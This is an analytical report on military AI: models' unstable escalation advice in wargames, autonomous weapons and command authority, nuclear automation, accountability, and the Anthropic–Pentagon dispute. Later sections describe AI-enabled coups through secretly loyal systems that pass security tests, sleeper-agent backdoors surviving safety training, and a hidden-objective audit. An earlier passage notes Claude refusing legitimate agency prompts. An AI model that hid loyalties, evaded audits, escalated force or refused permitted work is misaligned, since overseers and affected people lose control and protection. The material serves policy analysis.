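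Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, which would help with the contradictions in the CSIS benchmark. But it does so by making the model give its most likely answer more often, so if that answer is a strike, the model will recommend strikes more reliably. The reduction for Mistral-7B shows only that its most likely answers in this game were milder than its unusual ones.

An instruction to avoid escalation is also only one part of a briefing, and other parts may outweigh it. GPT-3.5 fired more often when given a list of priorities that included avoiding escalation, and GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint when it faced defeat by a deadline. A staff that relies on such an instruction should therefore test it on the model it uses, with realistic documents and the kind of deadlines real crises have, including in scenarios where the model's side is losing.

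### Whether leaders would follow the advice

These experiments are strong evidence that models' advice in a crisis can change with the model, the wording and the run, but hardly any evidence that leaders would follow it. In none of them could a human leader reject the model's answer or ask for another option. Even in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the experts and the models played separately, so no expert received a model's advice.

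Research on people is mixed. Automation bias could lead a tired staff to accept a bad recommendation, but officers in human wargames have refused to start a war over a lost drone. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear launches. But an adviser's influence is usually less direct. A model that drafts the options for a meeting can affect the decision by leaving one out, and the leader may not know that a model wrote the draft.

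Fixed lists of options make this influence hard to study. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and 39 percent of the other answers. They often combined options or attached conditions. In the arms-control scenarios, every model that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. Models that can write their own proposals may therefore be more flexible than they appear in these tests, though not necessarily more consistent.

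The tested models also aren't the ones armed forces use. None of these experiments included Grok, which was in use in Maven by June 2026. Military versions of other models may have their own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say such systems need separate tests.

Researchers could directly measure a model's influence on people by randomly giving some teams of officials restrained advice from a model, others aggressive advice and the rest none, without telling them that the advice varied. If all three groups made similar decisions, unstable advice would be mostly a nuisance. If the teams with aggressive advice attacked more often, the armed forces would have a reason to keep models out of crisis planning, or at least to show leaders several answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models' tendencies on people's decisions among the subjects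 still to be studied.

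## How far the decision to fire can be delegated

Ordering an attack requires command authority, which is the recognised power to order, limit and stop the use of force, with responsibility for it. A language model that drafts options for a crisis meeting does not have this authority. In the United States it passes from the president through the defence secretary to regional headquarters such as Central Command, and then through smaller units to the person at a console. Each level can pass on only the authority it has received, and usually adds its own limits.

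Rules of engagement contain many of these limits. They set when, where and against whom a unit may use force, and which decisions it must send up the chain of command. A pilot might be free to shoot back at anyone who fires first but need a general's approval to bomb an inhabited building. Air defence crews have a short version with three levels. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. A commander who switches from tight to free raises the risk to every unidentified aircraft without assessing each one.

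Such rules are a form of pre-delegation, or permission given in advance to use force under stated conditions. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Those commanders would still have had to judge whether the conditions applied, and they could have held back. In an autonomous weapon, software makes that judgement by comparing sensor data with a stored description, so the weapon will hold fire only for reasons that someone built in beforehand.

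### One decision in place of many

A person who pilots 12 drones against rocket launchers, one after another, makes 12 decisions, and looks again at the target and anyone near it before each one. A commander who releases 12 autonomous drones over the same valley makes one decision, before anyone knows when the drones will strike or what will be parked next to the launchers. The same legal requirements apply, but the commander has to meet them by predicting the conditions at the time of each strike.

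A single decision to launch many strikes also removes the chance to learn from a mistake. If each strike has a 5 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one mistake in 12 strikes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. An equally accurate pilot would start with the same odds, but could stop and ask questions after finding that the third target was a milk lorry mistaken for a launcher, while the drones would carry on. Software mistakes are also rarely unrelated, because copies of a program that misidentify one milk lorry will probably misidentify similar ones.

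### The limits a commander can set

Before activating a weapon, a commander can narrow what it may do. The table applies the usual limits to the launcher hunt.

| Limit | In the launcher hunt | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Mobile rocket launchers only | Other lorries may match the description |
| Area | A valley 5 km by 5 km | Civilians may enter it |
| Duration | 20 minutes | The situation may change sooner |
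| Number of strikes | At most two | The first may be the wrong one |
| Conditions for aborting | Break off if people or other vehicles are close | The sensors may miss them |
| Contact | Break off if the link fails | An enemy can stop the attack with a jammer |

The number of false targets a drone can be expected to meet depends on the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. If lorries that resemble launchers cross a valley 5 km by 5 km at a rate of three an hour, a drone searching there for 20 minutes will meet one on average. If it searches an area 10 km by 10 km with the same density of traffic for an hour, it will meet an average of 12. A commander who doubles the sides of the square and triples the time may feel that the order has grown only a little, although the expected number of false targets has grown twelvefold.

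A cap on the number of strikes limits the worst-case harm, which matters most when the software keeps making the same mistake. Conditions for aborting a strike are only as reliable as the sensors that check them, and a camera that may pick up a queue of cars won't detect a family in a cellar.

Contact differs from the other limits because it lets the commander change all of them. A vague order does less harm while the link works, since someone can correct it, but the order has to be right as written once the link fails.

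### An order that outlives its situation

At 2:00 p.m., a captain activates a drone to search a valley for launchers. The order allows one strike before 4:00, and as far as the captain knows there are no civilians there. At 2:20, jamming cuts the captain's link to the drone. At 2:45, villagers fleeing the fighting start to drive through the valley, and the captain sees them on video from another aircraft. At 3:10, the drone finds a launcher stopped beside a line of their cars and dives to attack it.

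The order's wording covers this strike, since the target is of the right type, in the right place and within the two hours. But the captain approved the attack assuming it would endanger no civilians, and by 3:10 the captain knows that to be false. If the link had been working, the captain would have had a duty to reconsider the attack and probably to call it off. Because the link was down, the strike still resulted from the order but no longer reflected anyone's current judgement.

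The next question is whether the captain should have expected the villagers at two o'clock. If the valley held the only road out, it was a bad order from the start to send the drone on a two-hour search without instructions for what to do if it lost its link. If nobody could have foreseen the villagers, the strike resembles a shell that was already in the air when a bus came round the corner, which the law makes allowance for. However, a shell is beyond recall for about a minute, and this drone was beyond recall for 50 minutes. The longer a weapon is beyond recall, the weaker the claim that a person decided on the particular strike.

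A ceasefire that begins at three is a simpler case than the villagers, and in a way a worse one, because nobody in the chain of command can authorize the attack any longer. The political leaders have withdrawn the order, but the drone cannot receive the withdrawal, so the other side sees a broken truce.

People have also kept following orders after a war ended. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda fought on a Philippine island until 1974, and stopped only when his former commander flew in to relieve him of his Second World War orders. Onoda could have believed the leaflets and newspapers that reported the end of the war, whereas a drone has only the checks its designers gave it.

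Designers can make a drone fly home or land when the link fails, search for only ten more minutes, or attack only targets that the operator marked beforehand. Each of these limits makes enemy jamming more effective. How strict the limits are should depend on where the drone operates. An hour without contact may endanger only enemy crews far out at sea, but ten minutes may be too long in an inhabited valley.

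### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) addresses part of this problem. It requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The captain's drone would have to stop at four o'clock. Whether it would also have to stop for the villagers depends on how broadly one interprets "other" constraints.

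The directive's central requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. On this view, a person can exercise enough judgement by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without approving each target.

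The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though some officials have said it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement, and calls him "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters at the time that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

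The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, though many weapons do not go through it. For those that do, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

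| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives on a truck its operator marked | No | A person selected the target |
| Missile that locks on after launch, fired so that only the chosen target should be in view | No | The directive counts this as semi-autonomous |
| Supervised battery defending a staffed base or crewed ship against missiles | No | Exempt, for attacks that are too fast or too numerous |
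| Supervised weapon defending deployed drones against objects | No | Exempt |
| Drone sent to find any launcher in a valley | Yes | A type of target is not a selected target |
| Approved drone with substantially different software or targets | Yes, again | The old approval no longer fits |

The missile in the second row relies on tactics rather than technology to keep the choice of target with its operator. If fired into a crowded area, it might select among several vehicles itself. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver.

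Outsiders can't judge how strict the review is because they can't tell whether it has rejected any weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The Pentagon must give Congress an annual report on its approvals until 2029. Those reports would be a better basis for judging the policy than its wording.

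### Whether the rules changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a yearly review, which is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. In early December the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

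The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes machines. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A drone that has lost its link doesn't meet that definition until the link returns, unless monitoring before launch and an automatic abort count as control. The memorandum doesn't settle whether they do, and its overall aim is to speed up the adoption of AI.

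Congress has considered putting firmer rules into law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), objected that the Pentagon's directive does not define its phrase about human judgement, and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that humans select targets by default, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions. A bill described in The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for every engagement that involves autonomous weapons.

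The Senate Armed Services Committee put a milder version into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the senior review into law and set out what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House's shorter version would mostly instruct the Pentagon to update the directive itself.

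A supervision requirement would be much stricter than the directive if it applied throughout a flight, because it would rule out most attacks under jamming. It would change little if a weapon only had to permit supervision while the link works. Negotiators for the two chambers merged their versions, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. The June wording therefore shows what senators wanted, but it may not bind the Pentagon.

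### When a missile leaves no time to choose

The exemption for supervised defences rests on the best argument for delegating the decision to fire, which is that people may not have time to make it. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that in about 90 seconds, and one at two and a half times the speed of sound in about half a minute. In that time the crew has to recognise the missile and launch something that will meet it well short of the ship, and if eight arrive together, no person can consider them one by one.

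Keeping the decision to fire in human hands can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

This argument justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The captain of the *Stark* had no time to choose once the missiles were close, but had plenty of time beforehand to decide whether to switch the gun to automatic. Such a gun also protects a small area around a ship, fires mostly at objects rather than people, and is watched by a crew that can turn it off. None of this is true of a drone hunting launchers in a valley. A ten-minute delay there may let a launcher escape or even fire, which is a real risk, but a normal one when checking a target.

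### Patriot and Aegis

Automatic defences can still kill the wrong people. The Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, did so during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's friend-or-foe signal wasn't working, and the battery lacked the data link that would have given its crew a wider view of the airspace. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen.

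The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the battery's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

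On 2 April a battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the officers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. They had not ordered it to fire. But the crew had overlooked that the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew had authority to prepare for an attack, but in that mode preparing was enough to launch one.

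A panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures had suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. Patriots fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during a campaign in which friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or roughly 4,600 for every Iraqi missile engaged. With so few real targets among so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of false alarms was dangerous. The panel recommended involving the operators more.

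Under today's directive, a supervised battery of this kind would not need senior review, because it is intended for use against objects such as missiles. The Tornado's crew died because the software had classified their aircraft as a missile.

Scharre contrasts the Patriot crews with navy crews who use Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. Each ship's officers write rules into Aegis for the situations they expect, test them, and decide which tracked objects may trigger a response. They can leave every launch to a person or let some happen automatically, and a separate switch blocks all firing. Scharre argues that Aegis crews treat automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 left too much judgement to the machine. The Aegis approach is careful pre-delegation, because the person under whose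 authority the software acts also decides how it will behave.

The comparison can't prove that the navy's approach is safer. An Aegis ship has a larger crew with different training, and in 2003 Aegis ships were not defending crowded airspace against ballistic missiles. Human judgement on Aegis ships has also failed badly. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, but people in the control room reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after the crew mistook it for an incoming missile. Both airmen ejected and survived.

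Automation did not cause the *Vincennes* disaster, and more automation might have prevented it. In the Patriot and Aegis cases, crews expected an attack and had incomplete information and very little time. Delegating the decision to software eases the time pressure but does not remove the influence of that expectation, because someone who expects an attack will also choose the software's settings.

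### Always and never

American weapons designers sum up the aim of nuclear command as "always" and "never", meaning that a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. The two goals conflict. Requiring two officers to act together makes an unauthorised launch much less likely. If each would wrongly launch in one case out of 1,000, and they act independently, both would do so in only one out of a million. But if each would also fail to carry out a genuine order 5 percent of the time, both would carry it out in only about 90 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95).

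Pre-delegation and automation have the opposite effect, making retaliation more certain but an unwanted launch more likely. In 2019 two American specialists in deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that faster missiles might leave the president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to guarantee a response. The argument for the ship's gun is the same, but the gun destroys a missile, whereas a nuclear response to a false alarm starts the war it was supposed to deter, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

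The best-known false alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning satellites signalled an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction because he doubted that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

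Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Officers above him would have had their own doubts and instruments, so nobody can be sure that a different report would have led to war. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. The case is still good evidence for keeping a person between a warning and a response, because his doubt came from knowledge of how wars begin, which the satellites did not measure. Software could include a rule to discount warnings of small attacks, but somebody would have had to foresee this error.

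### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so in 1985 it put into service a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked, partly from the account of Valery Yarynich, an officer who had helped to build it. The leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors detected the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and it had lost contact with the leaders, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

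By this account, Perimeter was not fully automatic, and its designers considered but rejected a version without the officers. In other descriptions, the machine has a larger role, and the details are still secret. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was in service.

When a drone loses its link, the safe choice is usually to stop. With Perimeter, however, silence from the leaders is one of the conditions for launching, which is why the system also needed evidence from sensors on the ground before acting on that silence.

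Defenders of Perimeter argue that it made war less likely. Leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, such as the one Petrov received, because retaliation would follow even if they died. This argument is serious, but it holds only if the leaders trust the system and the system is right. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy who didn't know it existed.

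### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two governments had said this together. The statement appeared in published accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections. Neither government appears to have since withdrawn it or turned it into a binding agreement.

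The statement covers the final decision but almost none of the steps that lead to it. It would allow AI to judge whether a warning is real, rank nuclear targets and draft the president's options. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons, including an autonomous drone that attacks a radar with a nuclear role. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would be in control under the statement's wording, but would depend almost completely on the software. The American nuclear policy of 2022 was broader. It promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. Russia, whose Perimeter system makes the question most pressing, took no part in the Lima statement.

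The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, proposed to ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee's June draft contained a similar ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban its use in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out, so its draft had much the same gap as the statement from Lima.

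## Who answers for an attack, and who controls the software

Suppose a drone sent to hunt rocket launchers kills the driver of a milk lorry. When the driver's family asks who is to blame, everyone involved can blame someone else. The operator only started the search, the commander did not choose the lorry as a target, and the developers knew nothing about the place where the drone was used.

### The responsibility gap

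Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, the developers can't fairly answer for a choice they neither made nor could predict, especially if they warned the army about the weapon's limits. The commander accepted a risk but had no control over which targets the weapon chose. Punishing the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer. Since no one can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

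Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argues that accountability requires "meaningful human control". ThePrint reported in March 2026 that some governments want new rules because the law of war places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Other governments think those duties already cover whoever uses the machine.

### One mistaken strike

The case of the milk lorry is easier to judge with some details filled in. In the developer's tests, the software mistook 3 percent of ordinary lorries for launchers, but 20 percent of tankers in the rain. The second figure was in an annex. The procurement office approved the weapon based on the average. One rainy morning, the commander, who had never seen the annex, sent the drone into a valley with a dairy.

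Blame normally requires both knowledge and control, and here several people had some of each. The developer knew about tankers and the commander knew about the dairy, but neither knew about both, because nobody had passed on a page of test results. The outcome looks like Sparrow's responsibility gap, but the same failure happens in organisations that have no autonomous weapons.

Command responsibility, the usual legal basis for holding superiors liable for crimes, fits the case poorly. It makes commanders guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for, and prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to launch. Many war crimes require intent or knowledge,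 although some courts have accepted recklessness, the standard that the UN mission applied to the Minab strike.

It is also unclear whether a commander who knows only an error rate has the knowledge the law requires. If each drone has a 3 percent chance of killing a civilian by mistake, a commander who launches 100 can expect three such deaths, and the chance of at least one is 95 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The commander knows somebody will probably die by mistake, but not who or where. The rule of proportionality takes account of such expected harm, but criminal courts usually ask what the accused knew about a particular attack.

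State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. A state answers for what its armed forces do, so the family would not need to show which officer failed. They would still have to show that the strike broke the law, and a strike based on a reasonable mistake may not have. Few courts will hear a claim against a foreign state. Governments more often pay without admitting fault. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and $4.5 million to the victims of the Belgrade embassy bombing. The CIA dismissed one officer over the embassy bombing and reprimanded six. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should have to pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. That would help the family, but it would not identify a person to blame, which Sparrow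 considers necessary.

Duties to test weapons matter because they determine what people should have known. Most states have a treaty obligation to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. A proper review would have shown the tanker figure to someone with the authority to forbid flights near dairies in the rain.

| What investigators find | Who has most to answer for |
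|---|---|
| The developer concealed the tanker results | The developer, for deceiving the buyer |
| Officials saw the results and set no limits | Those officials, and the state |
| The commander knew the results and launched anyway | The commander, possibly for a war crime |
| Good tests and careful planning did not reveal the problem | No individual; the state, if it accepts a duty to pay |

Only the last row describes a true responsibility gap, and that case resembles other accidents of war. The gap is much narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests, provided that armies test their weapons and keep the records. Without the records, every case looks like the one in the last row. A bill in Congress would require naming one accountable commander for each attack, but that commander could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame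 for a system that they barely controlled.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers also have some influence over how armed forces use their software, and this led to a public fight in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which is undisputed. Anthropic had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

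That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what surveillance could do. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limits.

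On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

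Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

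The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling, as does *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
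|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | A government-wide supply-chain law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may "manipulate" a product, even with good intentions |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

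The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws. The appeals court said that it had "no quarrel" with the Californian court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. Michael's memorandum supports both sides. He complains that Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press, which suggests retaliation, and that the company insisted on limits beyond those in the law, which is a contract dispute.

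On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) wrote that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court's record suggested it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until a court decides otherwise, only one of the two designations stands.

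### Whether a supplier can threaten command

A supplier's power over a military operation depends on how it enforces its limits on use. Anthropic set its limits in a contract. In the Californian case, Judge Rita Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could not have stopped an officer who broke the terms during an operation, and probably would not have known about the breach.

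Training gives a supplier more influence than a contract does, because a model can refuse a request wherever it is running. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody had meant to obstruct the agency. A similar refusal during an air raid could lead to deaths, though tests before installation should catch the more predictable refusals.

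The appeals court concentrated on future versions. A military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep installing new models, and the supplier shapes each one in training. The majority wrote that a military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. This is a good reason to be careful with any supplier, but a weak reason to single out Anthropic. In the Californian case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models and based its argument on a lack of trust in the company.

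The Pentagon's best evidence concerns exceptions to Anthropic's usage limits. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed one of those limits. That would have given company staff a say in individual operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Michael also worried that the company might switch the model off. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

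Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders face too much uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A related democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, wrote that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could buy a different model.

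A limit on the software that the supplier states before the sale is much like a missile's range. Commanders can plan around either one or buy a different product, and neither gives the manufacturer authority to order or stop an attack. A supplier that could secretly change the software, or that granted exceptions case by case, would threaten command authority. The Pentagon can reduce that threat by testing every version itself, keeping the old version running until the new one passes, and buying from several companies.

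### Obedient and secretly loyal software

Military AI could also be too obedient. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a leader who wants to seize power needs many of them to ignore that duty. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow needed troops to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three ways it could happen:

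- A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone.
- An insider at a developer builds in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later help the insider take power.
- A few officials or executives get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

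The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and raise the alarm. If each participant has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a plot of ten people stays intact 90 percent of the time, while a plot of 1,000 does so about once in 23,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real soldiers watch what others do, so either obedience or refusal can spread through a unit. Even so, under almost any assumption, a leader who needs ten people instead of 1,000 has a far better chance of keeping the plot intact.

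One objection is that human refusal is already a weak safeguard. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him and went ahead. Another objection is that armed forces will depend on human mechanics, drivers and cooks for a long time. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a coup does not need the whole army, and that a few battalions have been enough in the past when the rest stood aside. Their scenario still requires AI much more capable and more widely deployed than the systems armed forces are known to use today. A plotter would also have to govern afterwards, and people and businesses could refuse to cooperate.

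Secret loyalties may be hard to build, and some experiments suggest they would also be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A date trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person across thousands of situations, so the experiment shows only that a hidden behaviour can survive training.

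In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. Lin's order describes testing Claude by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with a baseline. A buyer who does only that is in a similar position to the fourth team.

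Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. The rules raise a question also at issue in the dispute over Claude, which is who decides what military AI should refuse to do. If developers train it to refuse orders they consider unlawful, a mistake could disable a legitimate defence. If the government decides alone, the safeguard may fail against the leaders it is meant to restrain. A short public list of forbidden acts, such as attacking the country's own parliament, would reduce both risks. Legislators and courts could approve the list, and no single official should be able to change it.

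### What the experts agreed in September

International talks have concentrated on a related issue, how much control people must keep over a weapon. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier proposal to apply the law of war through "a chain of responsible command and control". On 4 September 2026, the UN's expert group adopted by consensus a broader, non-binding set of elements. These define the weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, list ways to reduce risks during development and use, and deal with accountability. They also require control and human judgement, and require that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

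The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's Chair asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. If indirect control counts, a captain who sets a search area and a time limit has exercised control, even if jamming then cuts the link to the weapon. Otherwise, most autonomous weapons would fail to meet the standard once they lost contact.

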